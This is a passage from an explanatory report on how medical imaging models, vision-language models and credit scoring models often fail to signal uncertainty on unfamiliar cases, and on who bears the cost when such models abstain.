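A gain near zero under the heaviest damage is therefore weak evidence by itself. But Lehmann and colleagues also compared the whole risk-coverage curve with that of a perfect ranking, and this comparison accounts for the lower accuracy. The area between the two curves grew from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under grade 3 cloud, so the confidence ranking did get much worse.

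Their proposed explanation is that if damage to an image hardly changes its features, the final layer receives nearly the same numbers and returns nearly the same confidence, even though the details that distinguish one class from another are gone. They compared each encoder's features for clean and damaged images on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.82 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs, while the two groups lost about the same amount of accuracy. Confident errors on images whose features had changed more than the median made up 14% of cases for the satellite group and 6% for the other.

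This is a correlation among a few encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident. The images were not medical and were damaged artificially. Still, the explanation could apply to medical scans, since developers of medical software often want features that stay the same across scanners.

The usual corrections did not help much. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, barely changed the satellite group's calibration error under grade 3 cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five final layers helped somewhat. A final layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

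### Confidence that a model states in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. Users can ask how confident it is, but the number it returns is part of the generated text, not a softmax probability for a diagnosis. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hospital could use this number to decide which answers to accept.

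Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, assessed 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. Of these, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. Each model had to answer whether the slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and give a confidence from 0 to 100. About 70% of the patients' slices showed a tumour or changes related to treatment.

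The table gives sensitivity and specificity on the patients' slices, and the range of mean confidence across patients and volunteers. The last column gives the most slices a model could answer with at most 20% errors, using the best possible confidence threshold.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mean stated confidence | Coverage at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42% | 62% | 88–90% | 0% |
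| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20% | 87% | 67–73% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 98% | 67–70% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 47% | 87–89% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B, a medical model | 42% | 81% | 95% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 70% | 92–94% | 48.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, a reasoning model | 64% | 57% | 80–81% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model | 69% | 60% | 95–96% | 57.8% |

With a 5% error limit, no threshold worked for any model, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the right answers. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%.

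Some of the reference answers are debatable because annotators outlined lesions using several types of scan, and a lesion might be invisible on the one slice a model received. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues therefore retested four models using only large lesions and slices well away from any lesion. The models' coverage at the 5% limit was still zero.

The models missed small lesions most often, but their confidence was not much lower for these either. Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity nearly doubled from the smallest lesions to the largest, while its mean confidence rose only from 95% to 96%.

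Confidence depended mainly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B's mean confidence was 96.9% when it correctly reported a tumour and 97.0% when it reported one that was not there. When it answered that there was no tumour, the mean was 90.5% whether it was right or wrong. The contribution of this pattern to the covariance between confidence and correctness is

q(1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀) × (PPV − NPV)

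Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean confidence of "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. For Gemma-4-12B, μ₁ is higher than μ₀. Among the glioma patients, about 83% of its "yes" answers and 44% of its "no" answers were right, so the product is positive and confidence appears to track correctness. Among the healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the product is negative, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. This correlation changed sign between patients and volunteers for all eight models.

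A hospital could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whose scans it used for testing. InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on only 4% of the volunteers' slices, so it would have met the 5% limit without deferring any of them, but it missed more than half of the slices with lesions.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to errors on these scans, but this was not strictly a test of unfamiliar cases, because both collections are public and some models may have trained on them. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the biggest commercial systems.

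### Answers about missing images

Leading commercial models have failed a simpler test. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) posed 200 questions about images, such as which fracture an X-ray showed, without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models from 2025 described details of the absent images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. When the prompts included the kind of instructions that testers often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

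The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any image. The model sometimes replied that there was no image or that the findings were normal, but it named diseases more often. Common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a system could report a melanoma.

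The models behaved differently when the prompt stated that the image was missing. GPT-5.1, when asked to guess in that situation, was less accurate in most question categories, which Asadi and colleagues interpret as a switch to a more cautious way of answering. A hospital could use this by having ordinary software check that an image has arrived before the model runs.

A model can answer correctly without using the image. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) checks for this by asking each question with and without the image and comparing the answers. A hospital could do the same with a sample of its own scans, and distrust a model whose answers hardly change.

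Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The information an image adds is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, minus the uncertainty given both. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" in 95% of training cases, and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then raises the loss by 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. So where answers are easy to predict from the question alone, training does little to make the model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalizes the model for answering without the right one.

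Ahmed and colleagues' remedy includes training the model on every question four times: with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model has to decline to answer in the last three cases. They applied the remedy to ten models, training some of them several times from different random starts. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images. Afterwards, they did so for between 3% and 18%.

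After the training, the models gave no unsupported answers to blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The training also made models decline valid images. In four runs of one model, it declined between 3.5% and 25% of them, so a developer would need to check each trained version before using it.

### Questions that lack the necessary facts

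Text questions allow a cleaner test, because researchers can delete the fact that settles the answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to remove the key details from multiple-choice questions from medical exams and clinical training. They also made versions with an extra option to abstain. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, counting how many answers each prediction set needed to reach 90% coverage.

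Removing the key facts raised the models' uncertainty only slightly, while adding an option to abstain raised it much more. Models abstained most when they had that option and the facts were missing, but even accurate models often failed to abstain. Using larger models or step-by-step reasoning helped little.

The extra option may have enlarged the sets partly because there was one more answer to include. That does not explain why missing facts had so little effect. A language model decided which facts to remove, so some questions may have remained answerable. But a doctor who lost the decisive test result would normally become much less sure of the diagnosis, and these models did not.

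General benchmarks suggest that training a model to reason at length does not solve this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain on questions that have no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of such models differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, but their answers do not reflect the difference. If that is also true of medical models, a developer might get a better warning from the internal state than from the answer.

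### When confidence does fall

Confidence often falls on unfamiliar cases. In Google's test, a rare skin condition got lower confidence than a common one in about 72% of pairs. But many rare cases still got higher confidence than common ones, so a threshold that caught most rare cases would also flag many patients with common conditions. Confidence can be a stronger signal among familiar cases, as it was in the Dutch study of mammograms.

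Lehmann and colleagues also found milder failures under motion blur than under cloud. At grade 3, 13 of the 16 encoders had a calibration error below 0.2 under blur, compared with only one under cloud. For encoders trained on ordinary photographs, confidence tended to fall as the features moved further from their clean values, but the correlation was weak (−0.17). For those trained on satellite images, it was close to zero (−0.07).

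The severity of the change partly explains why some results are good and others bad, but resemblance to a known label probably matters more. A slightly blurred image weakens the evidence for every label, so the scores become more equal and confidence falls. A pink scar shares a feature with basal cell carcinoma, so the score for that label can stay well above the rest. In the test on surgical instruments, average confidence in the label "Grasper" was higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If the features barely respond to a change, as in the satellite encoders, confidence stays about the same.

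The results also depend on how developers obtain the confidence score. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite other research in which the probabilities of the answer's words, or the outputs of small models trained on the main model's internal state, were often more reliable than stated confidence. Their own negative results apply only to the number that a model writes in its reply. Training matters too, since the models that learned to decline blank images were trained on examples of them.

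A hospital can test for changes it expects. Before connecting a new scanner, it can run the model on past cases with known diagnoses and check whether confidence falls along with accuracy. It has no such evidence for a disease missing from both the training data and the test, and the 2019 contest is a good reason not to assume that confidence will be low.

### Failures in use

Published accounts of failures in hospitals describe whether the software flagged a scan but not how confident it was. Navarro-Ballester (2026) says in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* that methods for measuring uncertainty are not yet common in deployed or approved products, which often show only a simple confidence score.

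*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a child with bleeding in the brain at a busy general hospital. The hospital used software that moved abnormal head CT scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list, but its intended use did not include children. The software did not flag the child's scan, which stayed in the ordinary queue until the radiologist came across it several hours later. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality when taking the scan but did not alert anyone, assuming that the software would.

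The College calls this case a hypothetical illustration in one place and an anonymised clinical example in another, so it may not follow a real event closely. It is also unclear whether the software analyzed the scan and missed the bleeding or did not analyze it at all. The staff would have seen an unflagged scan either way, so they could not have told whether the software had found no bleeding or had abstained.

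Similar confusion has happened in practice. Sammer (2022), in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, mentions at least a couple of instances in which staff took the lack of a flag to mean that a child's scan was normal, when the software had not run on children. These are anecdotes that don't include what happened to the patients. The College also cites a 2022 warning from American radiologists about a program that failed to detect bleeding in a child's brain.

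A missing flag can also mislead staff about adult patients. The FDA has reminded radiologists that a patient may have a large blocked vessel in the brain even if triage software does not flag it, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*.

In the College's example, the hospital kept the software for adults and changed its reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list. This eligibility rule applies whatever the software returns. The College also recommends that radiographers report critical findings directly to radiologists. A simpler addition would be a visible "not assessed" label on every scan the software has not analysed.

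In the College's other example, an AI software's recall rate tripled, to nearly 50% of examinations, after a routine upgrade to a mammography system. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and the software's scores rose instead of becoming less certain. The clinical team noticed the jump in recalls, and a new threshold for the upgraded system brought the rate back to normal.

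Staff would almost certainly notice if the software flagged half of all women for recall. An upgrade that lowered the scores, as Philips machines did in the Swiss study, would reduce recalls, and a clinic might welcome the lighter workload and not recognize the problem until the missed cancers began to appear.

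## Whether lenders can see a wrong score

A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, but a lender learns of only one of its two kinds of mistake. If it approves someone who can't repay, the payments stop. Its records don't show the error when it rejects someone who would have repaid, because that person borrows elsewhere or goes without. A score for an unfamiliar applicant also has the usual three digits, so its appearance gives the lender no reason to check it.

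### How outcomes go missing

A lender trains its model on people it accepted in the past, then uses it to score everyone who applies. When the lender checks the model a year or two later, it again has outcomes only for the people it accepted. The check therefore leaves out the same kinds of people as the training data.

Suppose a lender breaks even when 10% of its borrowers default. It receives 1,000 applications from people with long credit files and 1,000 from people with thin ones. It accepts the applicants the model rates as low risk, whose predicted risk of default averages 5%.

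| | Long files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 100 |
| Defaults among the accepted | 40 | 5 |
| Rejected | 200 | 900 |
| Defaults the model predicts among the rejected | 60 (30%) | 270 (30%) |
| Defaults if the lender had accepted them | 60 (30%) | 72 (8%) |

The lender never sees the last row. Among the people it accepted, 5% defaulted in each group, as predicted, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Yet 828 of the 900 rejected applicants with thin files would have repaid, and lending to them would have been profitable. The lender's records would be the same if half of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. It will train its next model on the 900 borrowers it accepted, 800 of whom have long files.

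How much a lender can infer about rejected applicants depends on how it chose. Let X be the data on file, y whether the person would default, and a whether the lender accepts. Outcomes are "missing at random" if

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X)

This holds if the lender strictly followed a score based on X. A formula fitted to accepted borrowers can then sometimes extend to rejected ones, provided the same relationship continues beyond the accepted range.

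The condition fails if loan officers use information they don't record. Suppose they accept thin files only after a reassuring call to the employer, and 5% of those borrowers default. A model trained on the results would predict a 5% default risk for every similar file, including those where the call would have gone badly. The lender would see that error only after it stopped making the calls.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

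Reject inference means estimating the missing outcomes of rejected applicants and using the estimates to train or check a model. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on small loans made in Spain by the lender Monedo. Unusually, Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers it accepted in the ordinary way.

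Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample was typical, between 73% and 84% of the people it rejected would have been bad risks, and the other 16% to 27% would have been rejected wrongly.

The simplest method labels every rejected applicant as bad, which turns the lender's past decisions into evidence for themselves. Others are more careful:

- Hard cutoff augmentation labels each rejected applicant good or bad according to the existing model's score.
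- Parceling sorts rejected applicants into score bands and assigns each band a default rate, which the lender can set higher than the rate among accepted borrowers with similar scores.
- Reweighting gives more influence to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected ones, but it can't supply evidence about a kind of applicant the lender has never accepted.
- The Heckman model estimates acceptance and default together, to allow for unrecorded reasons behind the lender's decisions.

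The last column of the next table gives the share of bad risks among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. All the figures come from the randomly approved loans.

| Training method | AUC | Bad risks among the accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
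| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last method, the team's own, begins with a test for unfamiliar cases, trained on accepted borrowers. It sets aside the rejected applicants who differ most from those borrowers, because a model's predictions for them tend to be overconfident, and the most similar ones, because they would add little. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants whose predicted risk is very high or very low, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The filtering step contributed more to the gain than any other step. The method therefore works partly by abstaining, and the lender learns nothing more about its most unfamiliar applicants.

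The gain in training was modest, but checking the model only on accepted borrowers caused a much larger distortion. In a simulation, this check predicted that 1.4% of the people the model accepted would be bad risks, while the true figure among new applicants was 21%. For one simulated feature, applicants were most common in a range that contained no accepted borrowers.

Kozodoi and colleagues correct the check by randomly assigning outcomes to rejected applicants, based on an earlier model's probabilities. Someone with a 60% probability of default counts as a defaulter in about 60% of the runs, and the final estimate averages the runs. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. In the simulation, using even badly flawed probabilities gave a better estimate than ignoring the rejected applicants.

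An average can improve even when the results for one group are wrong. In the example of the 2,000 applicants, this procedure would mark about 30% of the rejected thin files as defaulters because the old model did, so it would seem to confirm the old model's error.

The lender could settle the question by approving 100 of the 900 people at random. About 8 would default if the true rate is 8%, and about 30 if the model is right. But random approval is expensive when the model is right. About 1,300 of the 1,967 loans Monedo approved at random went bad. A lender can bear such losses more easily on small loans than on mortgages.

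### Noisier scores for thin files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used rejected mortgage applicants' other debts to find out how those applicants fared. They could do this because more than 90% of applicants had at least one other credit product, such as a credit card or car loan. Their data were TransUnion credit records for 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They counted an application as rejected if a mortgage lender had requested the person's file and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. They then checked whether the person fell 90 days behind on a card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

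The tested score, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. It was also less accurate on thin files, with an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

Blattner and Nelson treat a score s as the applicant's true risk θ plus noise u, so s = θ + u. A lender that knows how noisy a score is should move its estimate towards the average of the applicant's group:

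estimate = (h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀)

Here μ is the group average, h is 1 divided by the variance of the noise, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true risk within the group. Suppose the group average is 650 on a scale where higher is safer, and true creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 50 points. Two applicants each score 720. If the noise in the first applicant's score has a standard deviation of 25 points, the best estimate of their true creditworthiness is 706. If the noise in the second applicant's score has a standard deviation of 55 points, the best estimate is 682. With a cutoff of 690, the lender accepts the first applicant and rejects the second. The ratio of 55 to 25 matches Blattner and Nelson's estimate that scores are 2.2 times as noisy for minority applicants.

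They tested whether a better algorithm would narrow the gap by building their own models from 219 items in the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants. They tried a simple statistical model and two machine-learning methods, trained a separate model for each group, and gave the smaller groups more weight. None of this meaningfully narrowed the gap. Separate models helped little because the same items predicted default in much the same way in every group.

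The contents of the files explained about half of the gap. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few accounts, a short history or a past default, and scores predict less well for anyone with such a file. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded default. Some of their missed payments may never have reached the credit bureaus, or their incomes may be more prone to sudden shocks. Adding records of payday loans did not help.

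These are estimates, since the researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and their measure misses people with no other credit. But they seem right to conclude that better data matter more than better algorithms, because no algorithm can recover a history that the file doesn't contain. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. A lender can supply some of the missing evidence by underwriting manually, which can include examining income, something credit scores leave out. A rejection adds no new repayment history, so the applicant's next score may be just as noisy.

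### Mortgage models before 2008

Lenders can at least see when a credit file is thin. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the files of risky mortgage borrowers looked the same as usual, but their relationship to default changed. Through securitization, lenders sold a growing share of these loans to investors, from about 30% of the subprime market in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer might learn from an interview. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that lenders therefore had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported facts, even if the unreported facts were poor. As a result, borrowers with a given score became riskier.

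An earlier version of the study, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict the share of later loans that would default within two years. It predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The errors grew for later loans. The table shows by how many percentage points three versions of the model underpredicted defaults.

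| | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted with each year's loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with the actual later change in house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices explain much, but not all, of the failure. Even the last version, which had information about future prices that no forecaster could have had, predicted too few defaults. Errors also appeared on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. For low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitization, a model fitted to earlier years had an average error close to zero.

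Regular refitting would have helped less in practice than the table suggests. The refitted model for 2005 used two years of repayment data on loans made in 2004, data that no lender had in 2005. Lenders do learn whether accepted applicants repay, unlike rejected ones, but in this case they learned it after making many more loans.

Lenders could have underwritten loans manually throughout, but on Rajan and colleagues' account they did so less because investors could not verify what it revealed and so would not pay for it. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on these loans, and by 2006 they explained almost half. Investors could also have abstained from buying loans without full proof of income and assets, on which the model's errors were larger from 2003 onwards, but the share of such loans among those they bought grew from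 about 25% to 45%.

In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's widened its margin for error by raising its model's predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60%. By then, the prices of securities backed by subprime loans had been falling for months.

### Payment relief during the pandemic

When the US government paused student loan payments in 2020, it also marked late loans as current, and this change to the records raised borrowers' credit scores. Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, follows borrowers who had been late in 2019 but not in default. Their median score rose from 501 to 575 in a year. A later program marked defaulted loans as current too, and the median score of borrowers who had been in default rose from 564 in early 2022 to 608 a year later.

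Student loan payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year credit bureaus received no reports of missed ones. By the end of that period, 9.7 million borrowers were behind, and 15.6% of student loan balances were more than 30 days late. The New York Fed worked out these figures by combining credit files with totals from the government's student aid office. A lender could not work them out from one applicant's file.

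The missing reports also distorted what a new model could learn. FICO (2026) studies which debts people with several kinds are most likely to keep paying. Student loans ranked last of five kinds in 2015–2017, second in 2020–2022, and last again in 2023–2025. A model trained on the middle period would have treated student loan payments as ones that people rarely miss.

The damage to lending decisions was probably smaller than these changes suggest. Median scores of 575 and 608 are still subprime, so many lenders would have refused these borrowers anyway. Decisions were most likely to change for borrowers whom the relief lifted just over a lender's cutoff.

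These borrowers' files could meet the usual minimum scoring criteria, but lenders knew the dates of the relief and could see which applicants had student loans. They could have required a higher score from those applicants or asked for a statement from the company that collects the loan payments. Neither the New York Fed's posts nor FICO's report describes lenders doing either. FICO does mention that credit card issuers tightened underwriting. Their new customers had an average score of 718 in 2025, up from 713 in 2019, but this is weak evidence of a deliberate safety margin because scores also rose generally over those years.

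### When student-loan reporting returned

Late student loan payments began to reappear on credit files in early 2025. Within one quarter, the share of balances reported as at least 90 days late rose from below 1% to nearly 8%. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) breaks down the fall in scores among newly late borrowers.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Newly late borrowers | Average change in score |
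|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| Above 720 | 0.4 million | −177 |

The 2.4 million people in the last two rows matter most to lenders, since many would have qualified for a new card, car loan or mortgage a few months earlier. Much of the fall in their scores was a delayed correction, because they were already missing payments when their scores were high.

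For some borrowers, the lower score was clearly more accurate. About 3.6 million people defaulted on federal student loans between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Their average score had fallen from 567 in late 2024 to 476 by the end of 2025. Many were also behind on other debts, including 56% of those with credit cards and nearly 40% of those with car loans.

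But a federal loan goes into default only after 270 days of missed payments, so these borrowers were in the most trouble. FICO suggests that others may have put student loans last because they were unfamiliar with paying, saw no consequences for not paying, or had problems with the companies that handle payments. A late payment caused by a billing mix-up looks the same on a credit file as one caused by a lost job, even though the first borrower may be a good risk for a car loan.

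Reporting has still not returned to normal for everyone. Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, reports that 10.9% of student loan balances were at least 90 days late in the third quarter of 2026, although Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, reports that fewer loans were newly becoming seriously late. In May, the New York Fed counted about 7 million borrowers from a discontinued repayment plan. Very few of them had started paying again, so their credit files could still make their finances look healthier than they were.

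Lenders had warning months before scores fell in 2025, because the year without reports ended in October 2024. A lender could have postponed decisions on applicants with student loans until the new reports arrived, or required higher scores from them until then. After the fall, it could have used manual underwriting to find out why a payment was late. The New York Fed's posts describe what happened to borrowers' scores and access to credit, but not whether lenders took any of these steps. A lender that relied on the old, higher scores will find out from later defaults whether they were too high, but it will not find out whether the new scores were too low for the people it rejects because of them.

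## Who bears the cost when a model declines a case

When a model declines a case, the patient or borrower avoids an answer that might have been wrong, but still needs a decision. Whether that person is better off depends mostly on what happens next, which varies widely between sectors.

| Case the model declines | What usually happens next | Main cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| A skin lesion outside DERM's limits | A dermatologist assesses it | Perhaps a longer wait |
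| A scan the software leaves to people | A radiologist reads it in the ordinary queue | Delay, which is serious if the scan is urgent |
| A loan applicant without a credit score | Many lenders refuse, and some underwrite manually | No loan, or a slower and possibly dearer one |

When a model declines a case, a patient is normally referred to an expert, but a borrower may get nothing. The burden also falls unevenly within each sector, because predictions tend to be least certain for people who are rare in the training data.

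### Higher average accuracy, wider gaps

Selective prediction helps a group only if the model's confidence predicts its mistakes within that group reasonably well. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that confidence often predicts mistakes poorly in the group for which the model is already least accurate.

In one of their five tests, the model had to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, and may do so with high confidence. These patients most need a correct answer because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

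The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients who all have fluid around their lungs. The model first answers every case, then abstains on the 300 cases where its confidence is lowest.

| | With a tube | Without a tube | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Right when the model answers every case | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 800 (80%) |
| Cases answered after abstention | 600 | 100 | 700 |
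| Right among those | 580 (97%) | 30 (30%) | 610 (87%) |

Abstention raises average accuracy from 80% to 87%, but it lowers accuracy for patients without a tube from 40% to 30%. The model also declines half of these patients, compared with a quarter of the others. A hospital that checked only average accuracy would conclude that abstention was working well.

Jones and colleagues compared real models with a benchmark that keeps as many right and wrong answers as the model does, but picks them at random from all the model's right and wrong answers, regardless of group. In the example, the benchmark would keep 610 of the 800 right answers and 90 of the 200 wrong ones. Patients without a tube would get about 61 right answers and 54 wrong ones, an accuracy of 53%. The real models did substantially worse than this benchmark on the least accurate group.

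On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, abstention raised accuracy for every group but widened the gap between groups. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more. On the chest X-rays, it rose and then fell.

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin m, which equals the model's confidence when an answer is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least τ, its accuracy is

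A(τ) = P(m ≥ τ) / [P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)]

They proved that when a group's margins follow a bell curve, or one of many other symmetrical shapes, raising the threshold always improves accuracy if the model is initially right on at least half of the group's cases. Otherwise, raising it always lowers accuracy. For example, if the margins have a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right on 40% of all cases but only 32% of those it answers at a threshold of 1. This rule can fail for lopsided distributions. On the chest X-rays, the worst group started above 50% and still lost accuracy at high thresholds.

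The analysis suggests narrowing the accuracy gap between groups before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues did this with group DRO, which trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, at about the same rate as the benchmark, although small gaps remained on the X-rays and one other dataset.

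Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, but not for a new patient. A hospital may have records of its patients' age and sex, but its staff would have to suspect that chest tubes mattered before they could label cases by whether a tube was present.

### Rules that take groups into account

Another remedy is to change which cases the model declines. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested this on income prediction, comparing groups by false-negative rate, the share of people with high incomes whom the model wrongly placed in the lower income class. When the model abstained based only on uncertainty, this rate differed between groups by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest gap between white men and Black women. Also withholding predictions at high risk of being unfair reduced the largest gap to 20 points, though overall performance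 improved slightly less.

Abstention can make a system fairer if its designers aim for that. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a model forced to decide every case cannot always meet certain fairness standards, such as equal error rates across groups.

The same paper warns that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups most. Suppose a lender needs at least 70% of borrowers to repay. In a large group, 1,600 of 2,000 past borrowers (80%) repaid, so the true rate probably lies between 78% and 82%. In a small group, 16 of 20 repaid, which is also 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A lender that required near certainty that the rate was at least 70% would decline everyone in the small group because it had seen so few of them.

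The paper's proposed method decides such cases by making the small group's prediction consistent with those for the broader groups it belongs to. It abstains only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This works well if the small group resembles the larger ones, but otherwise its members get a confident answer based on other people's records, which is the problem that tests for unfamiliar cases are meant to prevent.

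### Patients with black or brown skin

NICE requires a clinician to review the case whenever a hospital uses DERM on a patient with black or brown skin. Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists. One had no participants with black skin, and in the other, 1% of participants had black skin.

The evidence is limited partly because skin cancer is much rarer in these patients. NICE's consultees said Black and Asian people account for under 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses. The company's recent records show no missed cancers in patients with the two darkest skin types, but a rough calculation suggests there were too few cancers for this to prove much. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. If both shares applied to the 72,390 patients in the company's records up to November 2023, about 4,340 had skin cancer, fewer than 22 of them Black or Asian. Even if DERM caught all 22,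 its true miss rate for such patients could be as high as 13%.

The review can protect these patients without weakening DERM's existing safeguard, because it affects only patients DERM would otherwise discharge. A reviewer may find a cancer that DERM missed, and at worst agrees with DERM's mistaken decision to discharge.

Patients who don't have cancer bear most of the burden. Second readers of DERM's discharges have kept many healthy people on the urgent pathway. If reviewers are equally cautious with darker skin, a healthy patient with black skin is more likely to need another assessment than a healthy patient with white skin whom DERM discharges without a second reader. Some hospitals would struggle to provide that assessment, since at least ten NHS trusts had no consultant dermatologist in 2021.

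Some people would value a human review rather than see it as a burden. Patients interviewed about DERM liked how quickly they were assessed, but some said a professional's review was important for them to accept AI. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment.

More seriously, the reviewer may also be less accurate on darker skin. Skin Analytics told NICE that this is true of healthcare professionals in general, and that Black and Asian patients are therefore more often placed on non-urgent lists, where they can wait up to 12 months for a dermatologist. The company has an interest in this argument, but NICE also accepts that skin cancer is harder to detect in black or brown skin. However, removing the review would not shorten those waits, because patients are referred to the wrong list before DERM is involved.

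The review also need not slow evidence collection, because DERM still assesses the lesion and the hospital can compare DERM's label with the clinician's opinion and any biopsy. NICE's clinical experts recommend recording skin colour with a spectrophotometer, which measures melanin more accurately than the six-step Fitzpatrick scale.

DERM excludes lesions on the palms and soles from assessment. NICE notes that Black and Asian people are more likely to have lesions there, and that these lesions carry a higher risk of cancer. Referring patients with these lesions straight to a dermatologist is probably the safest choice for current patients. But unless clinics also photograph the lesions and record the diagnoses, developers will have little data to train a better version on, and the same groups will keep depending on scarce dermatology appointments.

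### Who has no credit score

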